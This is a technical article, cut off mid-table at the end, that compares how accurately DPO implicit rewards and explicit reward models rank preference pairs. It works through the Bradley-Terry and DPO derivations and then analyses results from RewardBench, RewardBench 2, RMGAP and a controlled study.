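# How accurately DPO implicit rewards rank responses compared with explicit reward models

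## What are implicit and explicit rewards, and how is their accuracy measured?

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, and a good one gives higher scores to the responses people prefer. Developers use these scores to train chat models, to pick the best of several answers, and to label new training data without paying annotators. The classic use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a reward model to human judgements and then adjust the language model until its responses score highly.

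*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on human judgements, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Anyone with a DPO-trained model and the model it started from can also score a response by how much likelier training has made it. This score is the implicit reward. An explicit reward model is a model trained to output a score. Both kinds learn from the same sort of data and can minimise the same loss, so one might expect them to rank responses about equally well. Testing this requires exact definitions of the two scores and of accuracy.

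### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

Both kinds of reward are learned from preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the standard recipe, a language model writes both responses and a human labeller marks the better one.

A pair records which response won but not by how much. To get from wins to scores, developers assume a statistical model of how the labels arise, and nearly all of them take the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has some hidden reward r(x, y), and that a labeller picks A over B with probability

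P(A beats B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two rewards, the reward margin, enters the formula. A margin of 0 means a coin flip, a margin of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a margin of 2 means about 88%.

Fitting a reward model then means finding scores under which the observed labels are as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

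−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It draws a practical conclusion too: one should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and should not read its raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt would leave the loss exactly where it was.

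### The explicit reward model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, its neural network (the backbone) produces a long vector of numbers called a hidden representation. The unembedding matrix ordinarily turns that vector into a probability for every possible next token.

To build an explicit reward model, a developer takes such a language model, usually one already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and adds a linear layer with a single output. The prompt and the complete response go through the backbone, and the layer multiplies the last hidden representation by a vector of learned weights. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*,

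r_explicit(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩,

where h(x, y) is the hidden representation of prompt and response together and u is the weight vector. The result is one number. Training on the Bradley–Terry loss usually adjusts both u and the backbone.

### The implicit reward

The implicit reward takes a few more steps to derive, and it starts from RLHF. Suppose a reward function r already exists. RLHF looks for a language model π (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) that earns high reward without drifting too far from a reference model π_ref, the model from which training started. It maximises

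average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses that π itself generates. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the positive number β sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average, that of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. So the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns it into something to minimise: the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now take the reference probabilities, multiply each by exp(r(x, y)/β), and divide by whatever total makes them sum to one. Call that total Z(x) and the resulting distribution π_opt. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions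 coincide. The best policy is therefore

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward responses. Computing it directly is infeasible because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt.

DPO reads the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

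The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term β·log Z(x) appears once in each reward and vanishes from the difference. And the difference is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. What remains is the implicit reward, which needs only two log-probabilities:

r_implicit(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

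A simple example shows how log Z(x) cancels. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with true rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, so their log-ratios are about 0.38 and −0.62. Each log-ratio is lower than the true reward by log Z(x), which is about 0.62, so the difference between them is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

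Substituting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can express the same preferences as explicit ones. For every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, there is some policy whose implicit reward equals it up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it doesn't change their ranking. The theorem does not cover what a particular network learns from a finite set of pairs, and any difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward has to come from that learning.

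### One loss, two ways of computing the score

Razin and colleagues point out that implicit and explicit reward models can share the training data, the loss function and the initial language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward from that model. The explicit reward depends on the hidden representation at the end of the response. The implicit reward is a sum over all the tokens in the response, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

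The output layers of explicit and implicit reward models differ greatly in size. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) count the parameters in each in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. With hidden representations of d numbers and a vocabulary of V tokens, the explicit layer has d parameters, while the implicit reward uses the full unembedding matrix, which has V × d. For typical sizes of d = 4,096 and V = 32,000, that is about four thousand parameters against 131 million. Zhang, Zhou and Cai also tested both on randomly flipped preference labels, which can be fitted only by memorising them. With the same backbone and optimisation settings, the implicit reward memorised the random labels completely, while the explicit reward model did no better than guessing.

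Zhang and colleagues argue from this that the implicit reward belongs to a richer family of functions and may need more data to reach the same error. That seems plausible, but the argument is loose. Their error bound assumes a finite list of candidate functions, and they acknowledge that for real networks it shows how error scales but gives no sharp guarantee. A model's ability to memorise noise also does not show how it will rank new pairs after training on sensible labels.

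The training recipes tend to differ as well. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, which introduced the RewardBench benchmark, note that developers commonly train explicit reward models for one pass over the data and DPO models for more than one. DPO also regularizes the trained model toward its reference model, while explicit reward models have no such constraint. A comparison of models released by different teams therefore reflects both the type of reward and any other differences in how the teams trained them.

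### A worked example

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, and suppose that the DPO-trained model and its reference model assign them these log-probabilities:

| Response | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −42 | −45 | +3 | 0.3 |
| B | −30 | −31 | +1 | 0.1 |

Both responses have become more likely during training, but A has gained more, so the implicit reward ranks A above B. The reward margin is 0.2, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is σ(0.2), or about 55%. The pair counts as correct if the labeller chose A and as an error if the labeller chose B, regardless of the size of the margin.

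B is still much more likely than A under the trained model. Its log-probability is 12 higher, which makes it about 160,000 times as probable. Reference-free scoring, which uses only the trained model's log-probability, would therefore reverse the ranking and put B first. Lambert and colleagues mention it as a fallback for when the reference model is unavailable. They also point out that, without some correction, longer responses tend to score lower because every token adds a negative number to the sum. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of what made B likely to begin with, such as its length or common phrasing.

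The subtraction works only with the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar one, accuracy fell to roughly chance. Some developers who release DPO models do not say clearly which reference model they used.

A DPO model can rank response A above response B by implicit reward and still be much more likely to write B. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. For the optimal policy, the gap in log-probability between two responses equals the reference model's gap plus the reward margin divided by β. In the example, the reference model put A behind by 14. Dividing the margin of 0.2 by a β of 0.1 adds 2, which leaves A behind by 12. A would overtake B only if the margin exceeded 1.4, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 80% that A is preferred. Yang and colleagues consider this a flaw in DPO as a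 way of training chat models, since the loss can fall while the model remains more likely to write the rejected response. It matters less when DPO is used as a source of rewards, because the implicit reward isn't meant to measure raw probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) test whether models assign higher raw probability to chosen responses. They also call this "ranking accuracy", although it differs from the accuracy of implicit rewards, and most of the tuned models they tested scored below 60%.

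### What β does and does not change

In the example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would increase the margin from 0.2 to 2 and the predicted preference for A from 55% to 88%. Lowering β to 0.03 would reduce the preference to about 51.5%. A scores higher in every case because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. After training, β therefore has no effect on any ranking, so RewardBench drops both β and Z(x) and compares only the log-ratios.

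During training, β helps determine which model DPO produces. The usual account, given in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), is that a small β lets the policy move far from the reference model in pursuit of reward and a large β keeps it close. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that β also affects how strongly the loss pushes the model. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the pair's two log-ratios, and its slope with respect to Δ is −β·σ(−βΔ). At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so Δ is 0 and the slope is −β/2. A smaller β therefore weakens the push, much as a lower learning rate would.

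The two effects oppose each other. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 at several values of β, using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. At the smallest values, the model hardly changed. Its distance from the reference peaked at β = 0.002, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect, though Kruzhilov still found it under AdamW when β was very small.

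Two implicit rewards trained on the same pairs at different β are different reward models, so low accuracy may reflect a poor choice of β or learning rate. This is hard to detect from the loss, which depends only on the product of β and Δ. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference model differed several-fold. Ranking accuracy, however, does not change with the scale of the scores.

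### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as one half:

accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ · pairs tied) / all pairs.

If a reward model ranks 700 of 1,000 pairs correctly, ties on 20 and gets 280 wrong, its accuracy is 71% when each tie counts as half correct. Guessing gives 50%. RewardBench and the more recent *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) count a pair as correct only when the chosen response scores strictly higher, which lowers the same model's accuracy to 70%. The choice seldom matters, because exact ties are rare when scores are real numbers with many decimal places. It does matter for an untrained DPO model, which is identical to its reference, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair is a tie. Its accuracy is 50% if ties count as half correct and 0% if they count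 as wrong.

A perfect reward model might not reach 100% accuracy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer A to B 55% of the time, about 45% of the labels on such pairs will contradict the right ranking. Lambert and colleagues report that several older test sets have ceilings between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree. A three-point gap between two reward models therefore means more on a test set with a 65% ceiling than on one where every label is verifiably right.

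Accuracy on pairs is also a fairly lenient measure. Rewards are often used for best-of-N, which means sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Zhou and Li test this with four responses per prompt and count an item as correct only when the right response scores higher than all three others. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

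A reward model's accuracy depends on the test pairs. In-distribution pairs come from the same source as the training pairs but are held out of training. Out-of-distribution pairs differ from the training data in their prompts, responses or annotators.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish two such differences in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Under prompt shift, the prompts come from a new source, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts is tested on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers judging both. Under response shift, the prompts stay the same but another model writes the responses. To produce this shift, they had versions of Llama 3 answer the held-out prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and had GPT-4 label the new pairs. Later work also distinguishes changes of wording that keep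 the meaning from changes of subject matter.

Out-of-distribution accuracy often matters most in practice. A language model's responses change as it trains, so a reward model used in that training soon scores responses unlike those it was trained on. The same happens when developers use a reward model to label responses to new prompts.

The DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, left open how the DPO policy would "generalize out of distribution, compared with learning from an explicit reward function". They took two models trained to summarise Reddit posts, one with DPO and one with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that optimises against an explicit reward model, and had both summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. When each model always chose its most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time and the PPO model's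 26% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues took this as initial evidence that DPO policies can generalise about as well as PPO policies, and called for more comprehensive study. The test evaluated summaries that the two models wrote, not how accurately the implicit reward, or the explicit reward model behind PPO, would rank a pair of news summaries written by someone else.

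## How do DPO models rank against classifiers on public reward-model benchmarks?

In March 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench, the first broad public test of the DPO paper's open question about generalisation. Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models on the same preference pairs. Some were explicit reward models, which the leaderboard calls classifiers, and many were DPO models scored by their implicit rewards. Explicit reward models took the top places, but the size of their lead over the DPO models depends a good deal on one section of the benchmark. The models also differ in so many other ways that the ranking alone does not isolate the effect of reward type.

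Ai2's *RewardBench* included DPO models because there were so many of them. Its launch announcement noted that DPO let most aligned models also serve as reward models, and at the time more DPO models than explicit reward models were publicly available. People used most of these DPO models as chatbots to write answers, not to grade them.

### How RewardBench works

The main benchmark has about 3,000 pairs in four sections. Lambert and colleagues wanted each label to have a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so that a good reward model could in principle rank every pair correctly. A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains about 17,000 pairs from older datasets, where the labels mostly reflect which response people liked better.

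| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answer from a strong chatbot, or one with a high rating | Answer from a weak chatbot, or one with a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answer that follows the instruction | Slightly worse answer, or a polished answer to a different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request, or a helpful reply to a harmless one that sounds harmful | The opposite behaviour |
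| Reasoning | 1,431 | Reference solution to a maths problem, or working code | Wrong solution from a language model, or code with a bug |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | The preferred response in an older dataset | The other response |

In the easiest Chat subset, the chosen responses come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Another Chat subset pairs two models of very different quality whose answers average almost the same length (1,790 and 1,774 characters), so a reward model gains little by preferring long answers. Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool language models that act as judges. In its largest subset, Neighbor, the rejected response answers a closely related but different instruction.

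Most sections count every pair equally. Reasoning instead gives equal weight to maths and code, although it has 447 maths pairs and 984 code pairs. Prior Sets takes a plain average over its four datasets, because the smallest has 221 pairs and the largest 9,000. The overall score is then

score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + ½ · Prior Sets) / 4.5.

Lambert and colleagues halved the weight of Prior Sets, partly because of noise and a lack of clearly defined tasks. Prior Sets therefore makes up one ninth of the overall score, so a nine-point difference there changes the overall score by one point.

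### The scores in 2024

The table below shows eight models from the mid-2024 results. The last column leaves out Prior Sets and averages the other four sections.

| Model | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Score | Without Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Explicit | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
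| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| stablelm-2-12b-chat | Implicit | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | Implicit | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.3 | 73.8 | 55.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
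| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Implicit | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 | 69.8 | 73.4 |

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B had the highest score, 89.0. Lambert and colleagues list it as a custom classifier, meaning its design departs from the usual single output layer. The best explicit reward model with the standard design, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, scored 83.6. The best DPO model, stablelm-2-12b-chat, scored 77.4. The larger tulu-2-dpo-70b scored 76.1, nearly 13 points below ArmoRM, despite having almost nine times as many parameters as ArmoRM.

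Scores varied more within each type than between the best models of each type. Explicit reward models scored from 45.4, which is below random guessing, to 89.0, and DPO models scored from 49.7 to 77.4. A developer who knew only that a model was an explicit reward model could not infer much about how well it would rank pairs.

### How much does the ranking owe to Prior Sets?

Prior Sets separates explicit reward models from DPO models more clearly than any other section of the benchmark. Among the top 20 open models, all eight explicit reward models scored between 71 and 76 on it, while the nine DPO models scored between 48 and 56. Some DPO models elsewhere in the full results scored as low as 41.

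RM-Mistral-7B scores 79.3 overall and tulu-2-dpo-70b scores 76.1, but most of this 3.2-point lead comes from Prior Sets. The overall score is the sum of the four main section scores and half the Prior Sets score, divided by 4.5. The main sections add up to 319.1 for RM-Mistral-7B and 316.0 for tulu-2-dpo-70b, and half the Prior Sets score adds 37.65 and 26.4, respectively. Without Prior Sets, the averages are 79.8 and 79.0, and the lead shrinks to 0.8 points.

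The DPO model stablelm-2-12b-chat ranks below the classifier RM-Mistral-7B when the overall score includes Prior Sets (77.4 vs. 79.3), but above it when the score excludes them (81.0 vs. 79.8).

The top of the table hardly changes without Prior Sets. ArmoRM's lead falls only from 12.9 points to 11.8 over tulu-2-dpo-70b, and from 11.6 to 9.8 over stablelm-2-12b-chat. Five explicit reward models still finish ahead of every DPO model, counting one that compares the two responses directly. Prior Sets therefore account for much of the order in the middle of the ranking, but they do not explain why the best reward models were explicit.

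Overlap in training data may have helped some explicit reward models on Prior Sets, but it cannot account for their whole lead over DPO models. UltraRM-13B and PairRM, which both did well there, had trained on the training splits of Anthropic's preference data, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) and OpenAI's summarisation data. Prior Sets draws on the test splits of the same datasets, so its pairs were largely in-distribution for these two models. Lambert and colleagues note that the Starling models had not used those training splits. Starling-RM-34B still scored 71.4 and the 7B Starling model 67.9, which is more than ten points above any DPO model.

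The size of the gap varies a lot between the four datasets:

| Prior Sets dataset | RM-Mistral-7B | Starling-RM-34B | tulu-2-dpo-70b | stablelm-2-12b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.0 | 66.4 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| Anthropic HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 87.8 | 87.3 | 58.4 | 51.6 |
| SHP | 80.9 | 67.1 | 45.4 | 37.4 |
| OpenAI summaries | 60.5 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 |

On summaries, RM-Mistral-7B is only about five points ahead of the two DPO models. On SHP it leads by at least 35 points, even though Lambert and colleagues kept only SHP pairs with a wide margin between the ratings, which should be easier to rank. Random guessing would score about 50%, but stablelm-2-12b-chat scored 37.4%. It ranked almost two thirds of the pairs backwards, so its implicit reward must track some feature that went with the less popular response. Lambert and colleagues do not identify the feature.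 They call for more research into the limits of the older datasets, which seems right because a model's rankings can differ from these labels even if it is not bad at judging correctness or safety.

### Where DPO models did well

Some DPO models beat nearly all the explicit reward models on Chat Hard. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2 and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 68.6. ArmoRM was the only explicit reward model to score higher, at 76.8, and the next best explicit model scored 65.8. This is surprising because Chat Hard is meant to be one of the most demanding sections.

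Most of the advantage comes from the Neighbor pairs, where the rejected response answers the wrong instruction. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked 83.6% of these correctly and SOLAR 80.6%, compared with 67.9% for ArmoRM. Starling-RM-34B ranked only 31.3% correctly, so it usually scored the response to the wrong instruction higher. But on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, ArmoRM (93.0%) and Starling-RM-34B (91.0%) did better than SOLAR (75.0%) and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (71.0%).

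Neighbor supplies 134 of the section's 456 pairs. Removing them and reweighting the rest lowers Qwen1.5-14B-Chat to 64.6 and raises Starling-RM-34B from 57.2 to 68.0. Qwen, the DPO model, goes from leading by 13 points to trailing by about three. Not all DPO models share this strength. Tulu-2-dpo-13b scored 71.6% on Neighbor but 25.0% on a similar subset where GPT-4 wrote the alternative instructions.

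Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored an oddly low 57.3 on Chat, the easiest section, where many much weaker chatbots exceeded 90. One possible cause is that it was scored against the wrong reference model, since Qwen's developers did not say which model they had started from. Dropping the reference model raised the Chat score by about 31 points, which makes a mismatch more plausible but does not prove it.

DPO models also scored well on Reasoning, but the maths pairs in that section may be a poor test of mathematical understanding. Every chosen solution is a reference answer and every rejected one is the output of a fine-tuned GPT-4, so a reward model can gain by recognising the style of the reference answers. An explicit reward model from the OpenAssistant project, with only 1.4 billion parameters, got 95.1% of the maths pairs right, compared with 76.3% for GPT-4 acting as a judge. The same model scored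 between 49% and 68% on the six programming languages. Two other explicit reward models scored below 10% on the maths pairs, which suggests that they strongly favour the style of the GPT-4 solutions. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that formats in the Reasoning section may contain spurious correlations of this sort.

The DPO model stablelm-2-12b-chat beats the explicit reward model RM-Mistral-7B on Reasoning by 89.4 to 77.0, and that lead puts it ahead overall when Prior Sets are excluded. The lead comes entirely from the maths pairs, where it scores 91.5% against 60.2%. RM-Mistral-7B is better in all six programming languages, averaging 93.8% against 87.4%. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how much weight a reader gives the maths pairs and Prior Sets, both of which are open to question.

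### What else differs between the models?

Even a benchmark with perfect labels could not separate the type of reward from the other choices that each team made.

The largest difference between the explicit reward models and the DPO models is probably the base model. ArmoRM and the next two explicit reward models on RewardBench all started from Llama 3 8B, which was new at the time. None of the DPO models that Lambert and colleagues tested did. They observe that only large models and models built on Llama 3 did well on both Chat Hard and Reasoning, so part of ArmoRM's lead over tulu-2-dpo-70b presumably comes from Llama 3 being better than Llama 2. A fairer comparison is between RM-Mistral-7B and Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, which both build on Mistral 7B, though their training data differ. The gap between them is 4.5 points, or 2.6 without Prior Sets.

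Training data can greatly affect scores even when everything else is the same. Zephyr-7b-alpha and zephyr-7b-beta are both DPO models built on Mistral 7B, and according to Lambert and colleagues they differ only in how the developers filtered the UltraFeedback pairs, yet one scored 74.3 on Safety and the other 61.0. Size also matters, but less reliably. The Tülu 2 DPO model scored 71.7 with 7 billion parameters and 76.1 with 70 billion, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 chat model scored slightly below the 7-billion one.

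Finally, the developers had different goals. Chatbot developers keep the version that writes the best answers, while reward-model developers keep the one that ranks pairs best, and may well use RewardBench to choose it.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the original benchmark with their scores on a new one. The correlation was weaker for other developers' models than for those the team had trained themselves, which they interpreted as possible overfitting to the original benchmark.

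Malik and colleagues trained 120 explicit reward models, varying the starting model, the data and settings such as the learning rate. On the same combined data, the best model starting from the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, and the best one starting from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 73.3. With Qwen as the starting point, the score rose from 63.7 when trained on one preference dataset to 73.3 when trained on two combined. Changing the starting model or the data thus moved scores by eight to ten points with no change in the type of reward. Many gaps between explicit and DPO models on the first RewardBench are smaller than that.

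Training length could also affect the comparison. Explicit reward models usually get a single pass over the data, but Malik and colleagues found that they can benefit from a second. Eight of their 18 best models were trained for two passes. Some older explicit reward models may therefore have scored lower than they could have with the same data.

### RewardBench 2 and its missing DPO models

RewardBench 2 is harder than its predecessor, with models scoring about 20 points lower on average. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the chance that they appeared in a model's training data. Three of its six domains revisit maths, safety and staying on topic. The other three are factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u") and questions with several equally good answers. In all but the last, a model must score the one correct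 response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. According to Ai2's leaderboard, the score for the last domain also depends on reward margins. A model does well there if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for right answers.

None of the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list is a DPO model scored by its implicit reward. Six are language models acting as judges, and the rest are trained reward models, led by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with a score of 84.1. The list covers only the top of the ranking, so DPO-scored models could appear further down.

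The paper's rows labelled "Tulu 8B DPO" show scores for explicit reward models, though the label is easy to misread as meaning implicit rewards. Malik and colleagues trained these reward models starting from a DPO model, with a new output layer. The best of them scored 68.7, about the same as the 68.2 of the best explicit reward model that started from the model before DPO.

The software has also changed. Ai2 documents an option for scoring DPO models under the first RewardBench and provides a separate script for RewardBench 2. DPO models were prominent in the 2024 comparison but are absent from the leading results of RewardBench 2. They may score poorly, or developers may no longer submit them, so RewardBench 2 gives no real evidence about the accuracy of implicit rewards.

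### RMGAP

RMGAP (Zhou and Li, May 2026) is the most recent public benchmark to include DPO models. It tests whether a reward model can adapt to a particular user's preferences when several answers are good but only one suits the request.

To build RMGAP, Zhou and Li start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request to define armed robbery, and have language models write four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then reads all four answers and writes a new prompt for each, designed so that this answer fits it best. For example, the terse, formal definition gets a prompt from someone preparing legal documents, while the long, chatty one gets a prompt from someone explaining the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each new prompt also gets two paraphrases. RMGAP has 1,097 of these sets, each with four responses and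 twelve prompts, across chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For maths and code, Zhou and Li check that the answers are correct, so that they differ only in how well they fit the prompt.

For each prompt, the response that fits is compared with each of the three that don't, giving three preference pairs. Random guessing scores 50% on these pairs and 25% in the best-of-four test.

A reward model that ignores the prompt scores at exactly the same levels. Suppose it always prefers longer answers. Each response is the chosen one for its own prompt and a rejected one for the other three, so every pair the model ranks correctly for one prompt, it ranks incorrectly for another. It scores 50% on pairs, and the response it ranks highest is right for one prompt in four. This makes RMGAP quite different from RewardBench's Chat section, where judging general quality is enough to rank most pairs correctly.

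| Model | Reward | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

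The two DPO models do only slightly better than chance. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO trails the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B by 12.6 points in pairwise accuracy and 15.5 points in best-of-four. The pairwise gap is largest on safety prompts (about 16 points) and smallest on writing and reasoning (just under 10).

The DPO models often rank responses incorrectly, but unstable scoring does not seem to be the cause. Zhou and Li also measured how often a model puts the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. The DPO models did so 59% and 56% of the time, about as often as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 58%.

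RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model, did worse than either of them. It scored 79.3 on RewardBench but almost exactly at chance on RMGAP. It may not account for the styles that prompts call for, or something may have gone wrong when Zhou and Li ran it.

These results warrant some caution because RMGAP includes only two DPO models, from 2023 and 2024, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 models came out in 2025. Language models also wrote all the responses and the new prompts, and did most of the checking, with people inspecting a random 20% of the sets. The labels concern style, so a reward model could do poorly on RMGAP and still be good at catching bugs or false statements.

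RMGAP includes a comparison that RewardBench lacked, between an explicit reward model and a DPO model with the same backbone. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, the explicit model, beats Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO by 7.3 points on pairs and 8.2 on best-of-four. The Skywork model on Llama 3.1 8B leads the explicit Tulu model by another 5.3 points on pairs. Both of these models are explicit, so reward type cannot explain this difference, which makes up more than two fifths of the 12.6-point headline gap. The remaining 7.3 points are better evidence about the effect of reward type, although models with the same backbone can still differ in their training pairs and settings.

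## What happens when both are trained on the same preferences?

To isolate the effect of reward type, one team has to train both kinds of reward from the same language model on the same preference pairs. Ai2 called the comparison between DPO models and explicit reward models "unstudied" when it released RewardBench in March 2024. Lin and colleagues carried out the first systematic study later that year. Their implicit and explicit rewards were equally accurate on average on pairs from the training source, but the explicit reward models were nearly three points more accurate on pairs from other sources.

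### The experiment

Lin and colleagues started with three instruction-following models: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward from each model on each of three preference datasets, using three random seeds. Because they ran DPO themselves, they knew which reference model to subtract and avoided the mismatch that may have hurt some released DPO models on RewardBench.

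The experiment used six datasets, three of them only for testing:

| Dataset | Pairs | Prompts | Labeller | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 22,000 | Conversations from the Chatbot Arena website | People | Training and testing |
| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | Multi-turn conversations with Claude | People | Training and testing |
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | Instructions from several public collections | GPT-4 | Training and testing |
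| Nectar | 365,000 | Chat logs and other datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Testing |
| WebGPT | 13,000 | Questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" | People | Testing |
| Summarisation | 92,000 | Reddit posts to summarise | People | Testing |

Each reward model ranked held-out pairs from its own training dataset. For the out-of-distribution test, it ranked pairs from the other five datasets. Switching datasets usually changes the prompts, the responses and the labeller at once.

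Lin and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for explicit reward models and DPO, using the two Gemma models and UltraFeedback, and kept the settings with the highest in-distribution accuracy. These were one pass over the data at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ for explicit reward models, and two passes at 1×10⁻⁶ with β = 0.03 for DPO. The researchers then used these settings for every other combination of model and dataset.

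### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The table gives the average accuracy over the three seeds, in per cent. A positive lead means that the explicit reward model did better.

| Base model | Training data | In-dist. implicit | In-dist. explicit | Explicit lead | Out-of-dist. implicit | Out-of-dist. explicit | Explicit lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | +0.7 | 59.2 | 62.2 | +3.0 |
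| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 64.1 | +4.4 |
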